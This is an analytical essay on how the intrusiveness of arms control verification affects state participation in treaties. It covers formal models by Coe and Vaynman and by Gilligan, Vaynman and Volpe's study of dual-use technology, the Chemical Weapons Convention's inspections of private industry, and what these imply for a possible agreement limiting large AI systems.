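# Verification intrusiveness and state participation in treaties, from chemical weapons to AI

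## What makes verification intrusive, and what counts as taking part

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, or the activities that lead to them, and many provide for verification, which means collecting information about a party's conduct and judging whether it complies. Verification can be as light as reading a government's annual report on itself, or as heavy as sending foreign inspectors through its factories and military bases. States often disagree about how much of it they can accept. The same disagreement now arises over artificial intelligence, because an agreement to limit how companies and governments train or use AI systems would probably need evidence from inside data centres, which hold trade secrets and sometimes military secrets.

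Suppose that 200 factories around the world could make a certain poison, and governments want a treaty to stop them. One draft lets inspectors enter any member's factory at two days' notice and take samples away, and thirty states join. A rival draft requires only a yearly declaration from each member that its factories make nothing forbidden, and 160 states join. Inspectors under the strict treaty would probably catch a cheat among its thirty members, but the treaty does not bind other states. The lax treaty binds most of the world, though a government willing to make the poison would presumably also lie in its declaration. A drafter choosing between them would want to know more about what the inspectors may do and where the factories are.

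### Joining a treaty and leaving it

A state participates in a treaty if the treaty binds it, and signatures are a poor guide to participation. Where a treaty calls for ratification, a signature shows only that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. The signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it accepts the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. Ratification often follows after the state's legislature has approved the text and passed the laws needed to carry it out. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

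A treaty does not bind the states that have ratified it until it enters into force, and each treaty normally sets its own condition for that. The examples in a United Nations handbook on the closing articles of treaties range from two ratifications, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to sixty, for the statute of the International Criminal Court. Once in force, a treaty applies only to the states that have consented to it.

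Members can also leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most of these rules, lets a state withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Arms control treaties commonly let a member leave after three or six months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state could therefore build up a civilian industry as a member in good standing, use it to make weapons, and then withdraw. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of sixteen government experts suggested that states consider how to respond to such a case, including by continuing verification after the state has left.

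### The parts of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much access, disclosure and loss of control a verification measure imposes on the inspected party. The least intrusive methods put nobody on the ground. States can use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence without the other side's cooperation. Treaties call these national technical means, which is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Remote monitoring is a broader term for observation by sensors or data feeds without an inspector at the site. It may still need the observed state's help. For example, the START I missile treaty of 1991 obliged each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count what was inside.

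An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to a facility or area under agreed rules, and most of the argument is about those rules. Five are important enough to compare across treaties: where inspectors may go, how much notice they give, what they may measure or take away, who sees the data, and who can refuse.

Treaties differ in how much access they give inspectors. A treaty may limit them to sites the state has declared, or to particular areas within those sites, perhaps picked at random. It may also let them request access to undeclared sites. Negotiators sometimes speak of "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which UNIDIR treats as an ideal that treaties rarely reach and probably should not.

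The amount of notice affects how much a violator could hide before inspectors arrive. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so the host can prepare. The host may learn of a short-notice inspection only just beforehand, but the inspection does not imply an accusation. A party requests a challenge inspection, also at short notice, because it suspects another party of a violation. UNIDIR expects challenge inspections to start more slowly than ordinary short-notice ones, since a treaty body usually has to consider the request and the accused government may quibble over every arrangement.

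Intrusiveness can depend more on inspectors' instruments than on their access. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could x-ray a missile canister to tell which type it held, but the machine's resolution was too coarse to show the design. It is harder to limit what a sample reveals. Laboratories have become much better at identifying minute traces, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reported, so a sampling clause that revealed little when negotiators wrote it may reveal much more twenty years later.

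Treaties also differ in who sees the results. Under some, only the inspected state and international staff with a legal duty of secrecy see a full report. Under others, every member receives the data, as with the nuclear test ban treaty's sensor network. A government might let an international agency keep a photograph but object to a rival's defence ministry having it.

Some treaties let a state refuse individual inspectors, or all inspectors of a given nationality. Under a "green light" rule, a challenge inspection needs a positive vote from a treaty body, while under a "red light" rule it goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it. A divided body would therefore block an inspection only under the green light rule. Some treaties let the accused state refuse an inspection outright, though other members may take that as a confession. Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. The UN Office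 for Disarmament Affairs found that members of some agreements use challenge inspections frequently, as a normal part of building confidence, while members of others hardly ever do.

Negotiators can trade these rules against one another. A government might open every building to inspectors who carry no instruments, or allow sampling in only one building. Many such bargains rely on managed access, meaning rules that let the inspected party shroud or restrict sensitive items as long as inspectors can still check compliance. The host may cover a machine, for instance, or switch off certain computers during the visit. Two treaties that differ on one rule are easy to rank by intrusiveness, but when they differ on several, the ranking depends on what the inspected state has to protect.

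### Military, commercial and political secrets

An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles will also see what else is there and perhaps how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. Information that proves compliance may also help a rival attack or compete, a problem known as the transparency–security tradeoff.

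Companies worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors. An inspector looking for chemical weapons in an ordinary chemical plant will mostly see legitimate production, including processes that a competitor would like to copy. UNIDIR reports that companies also fear the bad publicity of hosting an inspection at all, and the money and staff time it takes up. Covering machines does not address these last two fears, because they have little to do with secrecy.

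Political secrets concern a government's hold on power. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because the regime believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Many outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Governments with less to fear have a milder version of the same worry. The verification principles that UN members endorsed in 1988 include a warning against undue interference in a state's internal affairs.

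These secrets need different kinds of protection. Confidential reports may satisfy a company that mainly fears competitors. They do much less for a government that suspects the inspectors of spying, and such a government will probably care more about who is on the team and what equipment they bring.

### Why "depth" causes confusion

Writers on treaties often call an agreement "deep" to mean that it demands a lot of states, and sometimes to mean that it checks their compliance closely. Depth of obligation refers only to the first, how far a treaty requires states to change what they do. The legal scholar Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats the two as separate features of an agreement, and separates both from whether it is legally binding.

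The depth of a treaty obligation depends on what states would have done without it. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their strategic nuclear warheads, and the White House described it as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. The cuts were large, but the obligation was fairly shallow relative to existing plans.

People conflate the two ideas for a good reason. States that promise only what they already do have little cause to monitor one another. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) argues that once states promise more, they start to fear that others will cheat and so want monitoring. One would therefore expect deep obligations and close checks to appear in the same treaties.

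How much a treaty requires states to give up does not always match how intrusively it is verified. The treaty banning biological weapons outlaws an entire class of arms but has no inspectorate. Conversely, a country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by renouncing them, yet it receives regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. A deeper obligation can even make checking easier. Inspectors have to count missiles to verify a limit, but under a complete ban a single missile proves a violation. UNIDIR gives this as one reason why the negotiators of the INF Treaty chose a complete ban instead of leaving each side a small number.

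The distinction matters for membership because depth alone may keep states out. Raustiala thinks it plausible that states are less likely to join an agreement that demands especially large changes of them, though he offers this as a general expectation, not a measurement. If a demanding treaty with tough inspections has few members, the inspections may have contributed little to the low membership.

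### What a count of members leaves out

In the example of the poison, the strict treaty had 30 members and the lax one 160. Suppose that the 30 states host 170 of the 200 factories, while the 160 states host only 70. The strict treaty then reaches 85 per cent of the factories and the lax one 35 per cent. This share is called coverage, and it measures how much of the regulated activity takes place in participating states. The 30 members could just as easily host only ten factories between them, in which case the inspectors would produce excellent evidence, but only about states that nobody was worried about.

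Drafters sometimes make coverage a condition for entry into force. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, needed 55 parties, including industrialised states that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such conditions bring in the states that matter most from the outset. They also tend to delay the treaty, as the United Nations handbook acknowledges, because a few large states can hold up everyone else.

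Any coverage figure depends on the total it is measured against. Kyoto's threshold counted only the industrialised group's emissions. Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is an obvious measure for an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers usually count compute in operations or in chips. But chips may be in one country and belong to a company in another, and it would matter which country had joined. Coverage also falls if factories move to states outside the treaty, even if the number of members stays the same.

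High coverage may not be enough either. A treaty that covers 95 per cent of an activity can still miss the one state its members fear, and no treaty gives inspectors a legal right to check a state that has stayed out.

Members of the same treaty can also differ in how much scrutiny they accept. A state can join the Convention against Torture without allowing the treaty's committee to hear complaints against it, because that requires a separate, optional declaration. An optional protocol has a similar effect, creating what the United Nations guide calls a "two-tier system" in which some members take on obligations that others do not. In such cases it makes sense to count the states that accept the rule separately from those that accept the checks.

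### How verification can deter members and attract them

UNIDIR expects credible verification to encourage states to join a treaty, but to deter a small number that either do not intend to honour it or fear the intrusion. Better rules on access or data might bring in an honest government with secrets to protect. Few inspection systems could win over one that plans to cheat, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

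The legal scholar Guzman (2003) argues that monitoring makes a promise more credible by making the consequences of breaking it more serious. A government that is merely unsure it can comply, because its administration is weak, would face those consequences too if it failed.

Verification appeals to states because it gives them information about others. Most states get far more information from shared verification than they could gather alone, although when UNIDIR wrote, the United States still relied mainly on its own satellites and intelligence. The benefit is therefore probably greatest for states with weak intelligence services. The burden is also uneven. Treaties usually apply the same inspection rules to everyone, but a state with none of the 200 factories has nothing to open to inspectors and still learns about everyone else's. An intrusive treaty could therefore attract many members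 but lack the few it most needs to inspect.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs panel likewise concluded that multilateral verification can encourage universal membership, while noting a concern that it may not always be appropriate or feasible. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners, and neither document counts the states that joined or stayed away because of inspections. Such a count would be hard to make because the effect of inspections begins before anyone signs. Governments that find a draft too intrusive can negotiate weaker inspections and then join. A treaty with mild inspections may therefore have nearly universal membership because its negotiators gave up stricter rules.

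## When inspections make agreement impossible, and when they do not

Many large treaties require little of their members, which suggests that a treaty must require little to attract many members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, supplied part of this argument. They were answering the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaty promises with little threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it proved little, because governments choose which treaties to make. They compared these governments to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals because it has switched to easier music. In their view, most treaties require only modest changes from what states would have done anyway, so members gain little by cheating.

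Cheating becomes more tempting as a treaty requires more of its members. In one tariff example, two countries agree to cut their tariffs on each other from 100 per cent, and each responds to cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5 per cent cut survives if this punishment lasts two periods. The largest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, and only if a single violation ends the agreement for good.

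That explains why shallow treaties are easy to keep, but not why they would have more members. The same three authors modeled membership in 1998, and Gilligan described and disputed their model in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Suppose eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members vote on one limit for all of them, and under majority voting they get the limit the middle member wants. If all eleven join, the middle member is the sixth state. If only the five greenest join, it is the third, and the limit is much stricter. Each reluctant state that joins loosens the limit for everyone, so founders who want all eleven to join have to accept a looser limit.

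### Separate limits for each member

Gilligan replied that the weakening comes from giving every member the same limit. A state that wants to keep polluting would like a generous limit for itself, but it gains nothing if its greener neighbours pollute more, so relaxing their limits does not help persuade it to join.

In his own model, a state chosen at random proposes a list of members and a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty that round and the bargaining continues. Once all of them accept, the members punish any cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

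Gilligan works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its emissions to 1.34, the greener state that proposes the treaty cuts to 0.51, and the other three cut to 0.11 each. If the four greener states could commit to leaving the fifth out, the total would be about 3.5, and the three that did not propose the treaty would emit 0.33 each. Most members therefore cut more under the larger treaty, but the proposer uses some of the gain to pollute slightly more.

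The fifth state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, but in the model its refusal would block the treaty for everyone. Real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. His result shows that a reluctant member need not weaken what the others promise, but not that the reluctant state would join.

The history he cites fits fairly well. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set different levels for different countries. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals. The euro, by contrast, needed a single money supply for all its members, and European governments did argue over whether a "hard core" should go ahead alone.

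Gilligan's model does not include verification. States punish cheating without first having to detect it, and they have no secrets that inspections could expose. His result suggests that deep obligations can coexist with wide membership if each state gets its own terms, but it leaves open whether intrusive inspections can too.

Treaties usually apply the same inspection rules to every member, so these rules look more like the euro than like pollution limits, which can differ between states. If the rules must be the same for everyone, they can be no more intrusive than the most secretive invited state will accept. Negotiators could instead give a reluctant state lighter inspections, as the proposer in Gilligan's model gives it a looser pollution limit. But lighter inspections would leave the other members less sure of what that state is doing, whereas they would still know what a looser pollution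 limit allows.

### The Coe–Vaynman model

Coe and Vaynman modelled the decision to let inspectors in. In their model, two states, here called the monitor and the arming state, dispute something worth 1 in every round, such as territory or influence. The rounds continue indefinitely.

In each round, the monitor first either takes a costly action or offers a way to split the disputed value. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or the monitor's own arms build-up. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If the state accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons.

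An investment succeeds with a fixed probability. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it. If it fails, the arming state has to try again, and the monitor may detect the failed attempt. Detection is less likely when the arming state is closed, because the monitor then has only its national technical means. The basic model has no false alarms.

Without an agreement, the arming state invests in weapons because a better-armed state can demand a bigger share. The monitor may attack or build up its own forces to prevent that. Coe and Vaynman explain that the arming state also keeps inspectors out because openness would leave it worse off in a conflict. It is not trying to hide the weapons programme, which the monitor already expects.

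An arms control deal avoids these costs. The monitor offers better terms, the arming state refrains from arming, and the terms lapse if the monitor catches it cheating. If satellites and spies detect cheating often enough, the arming state can stay closed. Otherwise it has to open up, and the deal must then meet two requirements. With single letters in place of Coe and Vaynman's subscripts, they are:

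Transparency requirement: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)

Security requirement: 1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | How much a payoff one round from now is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Probability that one round of investment produces the new weapons | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of investing for one round | 0.1 |
| τ | Probability that the monitor, with access, detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
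| N | Value of conflict to the arming state once it has the new weapons | 6 |
| M | Value of conflict to the monitor while the arming state is open | 6.5 or more |
| V | Value to the arming state of having no deal | 2.5 |
| P | Value to the arming state of being punished while open: its value from conflict if the monitor prefers conflict to having no deal, and otherwise V | 2.5 or less |
| S | Surplus: the total value, minus P and minus the larger of M and the monitor's value from having no deal | 1 |
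| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of everything in dispute, over all rounds | 10 |

The left side of the transparency requirement is what the arming state stands to lose, multiplied by the probability that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapons programme succeeds (λ) or because it fails and the monitor detects it (τ(1 − λ)). The right side is the expected gain from getting the weapons, minus the cost of trying.

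The security requirement concerns each side's best way of abandoning the deal openly. The monitor can wait until inspectors have gathered useful information and then attack. The arming state can expel the inspectors and start arming. The deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get that way. If the two amounts add up to more than the total value in dispute, no division can satisfy both. (The 1 on the left is the value of the current round, which the two have already divided.)

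In the model, if inspectors learn nothing of military use (access leaves M unchanged), a deal is always possible and does not require perfect detection. This holds even if the arming state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would see any cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than without a deal, while both sides would avoid the costs of arming and conflict. Coe and Vaynman therefore attribute failure to what else inspectors see, not to the difficulty of catching cheats. Their conclusion depends on enough access always making detection nearly certain, which seems plausible for missile factories but less so for an activity that fits in a small room.

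### A worked example

The numbers in the table are invented, but they illustrate how the two requirements interact. Suppose also that the monitor's own intelligence detects a failed attempt with probability 0.2. While the arming state is closed, conflict is worth 6.5 to the monitor and 2.5 to the arming state. Conflict destroys 1 of the 10 units at stake, and a deal would save that unit.

Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict. The minimum payoffs they would accept to stay at peace add up to 10, but peace is worth only about 9.64 once the arming state has spent money on weapons. A deal without inspectors also fails, because the arming state would gain 0.53 by cheating and faces an expected punishment of only 0.32. Satellites and spies would have to detect cheating with a probability of about 0.49 to deter it.

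Suppose that inspectors are let in, and that each unit of detection they add shifts *a* units of a conflict's value from the arming state to the monitor. If *a* is 0.5, raising detection from 0.2 to 0.6 makes conflict worth 0.2 more to the monitor and 0.2 less to the arming state.

| Rate *a* | Detection needed for compliance | Highest detection that is secure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
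| 0 | 0.49 | No limit | Deal possible |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | No limit | Deal possible |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Deal possible in a narrow range |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 | No deal |

The security limit comes from what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Because it has that option, it needs at least 3.09 of the 10 units to stay in the deal, which leaves at most 6.91 for the monitor. When *a* is 1.5, detection of 0.66 makes conflict worth about 7.19 to the monitor, so it would rather fight than accept 6.91. The arming state can foresee this and keeps the inspectors out. With these numbers, no deal is possible once *a* passes about 1.06.

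The detection needed for compliance also rises with *a*, because a state that has admitted inspectors has less to lose from the conflict that follows if they catch it cheating. Their access has already weakened its position in that conflict. Greater intrusiveness therefore partly undoes its own deterrent effect.

Managed access can be read as an attempt to reduce *a*. If covering sensitive equipment cut *a* from 1.5 to 0.75, and inspectors could still detect cheating just as well, a deal would work at any detection level between about 0.55 and 0.75. An independent agency that told the monitor only whether the arming state was complying could reduce *a* further. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust the agency to report violations and keep rival spies out.

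The temptation to cheat also affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. Coe and Vaynman expect a state with advanced nuclear skills to need closer monitoring, because a secret programme would succeed sooner. They also expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a hidden weapon changes the balance of power more when its owner is supposed to have none. UNIDIR's argument for complete bans suggests that bans are easier to verify than limits, so which is easier depends on which effect is larger.

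Coe and Vaynman also expect the tradeoff to be worse when the activity is small, quick or close to military secrets. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, but turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a government could do at many military bases, so a ban on that step would need inspectors at those bases. Outsiders already know more about an open society with civilian-owned plants than about a closed one whose army runs the plants, so the open society has less to fear from inspectors.

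### Which technologies inspectors can check safely

Most weapons technology is "dual use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the term covers two separate problems.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell an object's military use from its civilian use. This depends on the object's physical properties, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need more information to verify a limit.

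The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to reveal something outside the treaty, such as other weapons that share its parts or sit on the same base. In the worked example, low distinguishability makes a given level of detection harder to reach, and high integration raises *a*.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760, from artillery and machine guns to lasers and cyber weapons. They left out components and production methods. Some technologies changed so much that they count as two or more cases, for a total of 29.

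| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2: long-range rockets from 1970 and space technology before 1970 | The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on both |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | States agreed limits on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
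| Easy to tell apart | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

States can accept intrusive inspections of nuclear technology even though its military use is very hard to detect from outside. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so finding it by satellite does not establish its purpose. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so an inspector there learns little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they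 raised no wider concern about national security and saw some benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

Warships present the opposite combination. Navies use them for many purposes and a shipyard holds plenty of secrets, but a foreign intelligence service can recognise a battleship under construction without going inside. Vaynman and Volpe found eight instances of limits on technologies of this kind that involved no cooperative monitoring. In seven others, where the weapons were small or mobile, states allowed inspections but restricted them. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at named ports of entry.

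Space technology is perhaps the most useful case, because it changed while the two main rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites were few and specialised, and American analysts thought it would be very hard to hide a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without inspections. During the 1970s satellites gained many more military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much.

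Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, so technology was not the only change. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first round was already stuck on verification before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The two governments also signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June of that year.

The evidence from missiles themselves is more ambiguous. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union both launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, but limits succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' move into underground silos, which made them easy to tell from space rockets. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so this case alone cannot show which mattered more.

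The dataset supports the general pattern, but it does not measure how large either effect is. Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the negotiating problems themselves, from case studies. The most favourable group has only two cases, both strategic technologies that the superpowers had strong reasons to limit. They also count the biological weapons treaty as support because it was so hard to verify, but a theory that can explain both a failure to agree and an agreement without checks is difficult to refute.

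Vaynman and Volpe excluded semiconductors and high-performance computers, both important to AI, from their 24 technologies because they are not weapons. When they coded some of the excluded technologies for comparison, they rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They left such technologies out partly because states had seen little benefit in limiting them. Including them would have counted the absence of treaties as support for the theory and made it look better than it is.

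They expect AI to belong in the same group, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control, because they think inspectors would need to see inside AI systems to tell military from civilian ones, and states would refuse. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what AI they possess. The inspection problem is a strong argument against a treaty that bans only military AI, but a weaker one against a treaty that limits all very large AI systems, since inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian ones.

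Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made limits on mechanised armies much easier to check. The economic cost was presumably far too high. A general limit on AI would also have an economic cost, and neither theory predicts whether governments would accept it.

### What the models leave out

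Coe and Vaynman model an agreement between two states. Their appendix extends the model so that both can arm and inspect each other, and the main results still hold. If access would reveal too much about either side, there is no deal. Because the model has only two states, it cannot predict how many would join a treaty open to all.

In a treaty with many members, a state might be happy to let a hundred others see its factories but refuse to join because of one rival. Its decision could then depend on the rules about who inspects and who sees the data. The number of members also affects the value of a deal, because a member may gain little from one more small state's compliance, and a state that stays out may benefit from the others' restraint anyway. Gilligan includes many states but takes detection for granted, while Coe and Vaynman examine detection but not agreements among many states.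 Vaynman and Volpe accept that the effects of technology may vary with the number of states involved, but leave the question to later research.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman chose this simplification because they think domestic fights over arms control are difficult mainly when the tradeoff is severe, with one country's hawks demanding inspections so intrusive that the other country refuses them. The models can easily include a ruler's fear of being overthrown, as a worse outcome in conflict, but they can't easily include a legislature that refuses to ratify a treaty in order to embarrass the president.

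Before the 1987 INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their military had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. If the leaders were right, officials trying to avoid embarrassment had helped block inspections that would have done the country little harm.

For treaties on civilian technology, the most serious omission in these theories is probably industry. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness hurts the inspected state only by weakening its position in a conflict. But a company that loses a trade secret during an inspection is harmed even if every state complies and no conflict ever occurs. Vaynman and Volpe do consider industrial espionage, but they treat it as harm to the national economy that governments rank below military risks, and companies make no decisions in their theory.

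In the worked example, such losses could prevent a deal even in the easiest case, where *a* is 0 and inspectors learn nothing of military value. If inspections cost the arming state's companies 0.05 of the 1 at stake in every round, the losses over all future rounds add up to 0.5, half of everything the deal saves. The arming state would then do better by cheating, even if it were certain to be caught. Coe and Vaynman accept that a high enough running cost could prevent a deal by itself, though they suspect that this is rare. But they were thinking of the inspectors' budget, which is usually tiny compared with the cost of an arms race, and not of what companies might lose.

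## The Chemical Weapons Convention and inspections of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a large-scale test of whether companies will accept arms inspectors. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and opens privately owned chemical plants to international inspection. The treaty dates from 1993 and entered into force in 1997. By December 2025 it had 193 members, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Of the four UN members still outside it, Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had never signed.

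The inspectors work for the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. In 2023 they finished overseeing the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. Few members had any to declare, so the ban itself required little change from most governments. Letting foreign inspectors into factories was new, and it affected companies that had never made a weapon.

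### How chemical producers came to support inspections

The convention had to cover commercial plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. But the big producers disagreed about letting inspectors in, and protecting trade secrets was a key issue in the talks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported. The producers agreed on a joint statement in 1989, at a conference with some 70 governments. Australia's chief industry delegate said that the world's chemical industry had never before made a statement on anything.

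The main trade group for American chemical producers, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, also helped draft the provisions on inspections and confidential business information, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a pro-treaty fact sheet in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. The association tested the rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Governments ran trials too. United Nations records list an Australian paper from February 1992 on a trial inspection of the kind of plant that makes chemicals in bulk for ordinary commerce.

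Opponents drew the opposite lesson from trials sponsored by the US government. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that the trials pointed to a loss of confidential information. It also warned that up to 8,000 American companies might face new reporting requirements, and that most of them did not know it. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* put the number of affected companies at about 2,000. Both sides were campaigning, so neither is a neutral source on what the trial inspectors learned. The later British record suggests that many more companies fill in forms than are inspected.

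Protecting exports was one reason for American producers to back ratification. In a letter reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president told the Senate that the industry exported $60 billion a year and stood to lose "hundreds of millions" in foreign sales if the United States stayed out. The treaty restricts members' trade with non-members, which would have included the United States. The loss would have been large for the companies concerned but small for the industry, since $600 million was 1 per cent of its exports.

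Trade probably does not fully explain the industry's support. By 1997 the association, whose members had over 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, had supported the treaty for more than a decade, so its support began well before negotiators finished the text in 1992. Companies that sell medicines and farm chemicals presumably also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. FAS recorded that in March 1997 one of the association's leaders said senators still acted surprised that the industry supported the treaty. The Senate approved it the following month.

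### Which plants inspectors may visit

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how much commerce depends on them. A fourth category covers plants that make other "discrete organic chemicals", a term for nearly all carbon compounds. These chemicals may be harmless, but the equipment that makes them could often make more dangerous ones. The limits below come from the treaty and from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British companies.

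| Category | What it contains | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, blister agents and others with almost no peaceful use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
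| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
| Other plants | Discrete organic chemicals on none of the lists | More than 200 tonnes in total, or of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

Companies must declare their activities at lower levels than those that make a plant subject to inspection. For Schedule 2, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets declaration thresholds of 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and these cover plants that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. For Schedule 3, the threshold is 30 tonnes. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the treaty exempts sites that make only explosives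 or hydrocarbons from this fourth category. Inspections of the remaining sites in the category could not begin until the fourth year after the treaty entered into force.

The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, the yearly maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or twenty, whichever is lower. The countries with the most plants therefore receive the least scrutiny per plant. A country reaches the cap at 340 sites, and one with 3,400 would still receive at most twenty inspections a year, an average of one per plant every 170 years.

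Britain publishes its inspection numbers in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It received ten inspections of all kinds in 2024 and five in 2025. Since 1997 inspectors have made 48 visits to Schedule 2 sites, 8 to Schedule 3 sites and 93 to other plants, or about five a year in total. Schedule 3 sites and other plants accounted for 70 declarations in 2024. If each declaration covered one site, the cap on visits to these sites that year was six, and they received six. At the 2015 to 2019 rate, an average British plant in the "other plants" category would be inspected about once every fourteen or fifteen years.

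Most British companies affected by the treaty only have to do paperwork. The government collects information from about 350 organisations a year, but in 2025 only 75 made the individual declarations for Schedule 2 or the fourth category that can lead to an inspection. None made individual declarations for Schedule 3.

### One routine inspection, from selection to report

Suppose a British plant uses 20 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical with an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. The OPCW selects the plant using an algorithm based on the risk the site poses and the time since its last inspection. Inspectors have typically visited Schedule 2 sites in Britain every three or four years. The OPCW notifies the British government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant, and officials telephone the company immediately.

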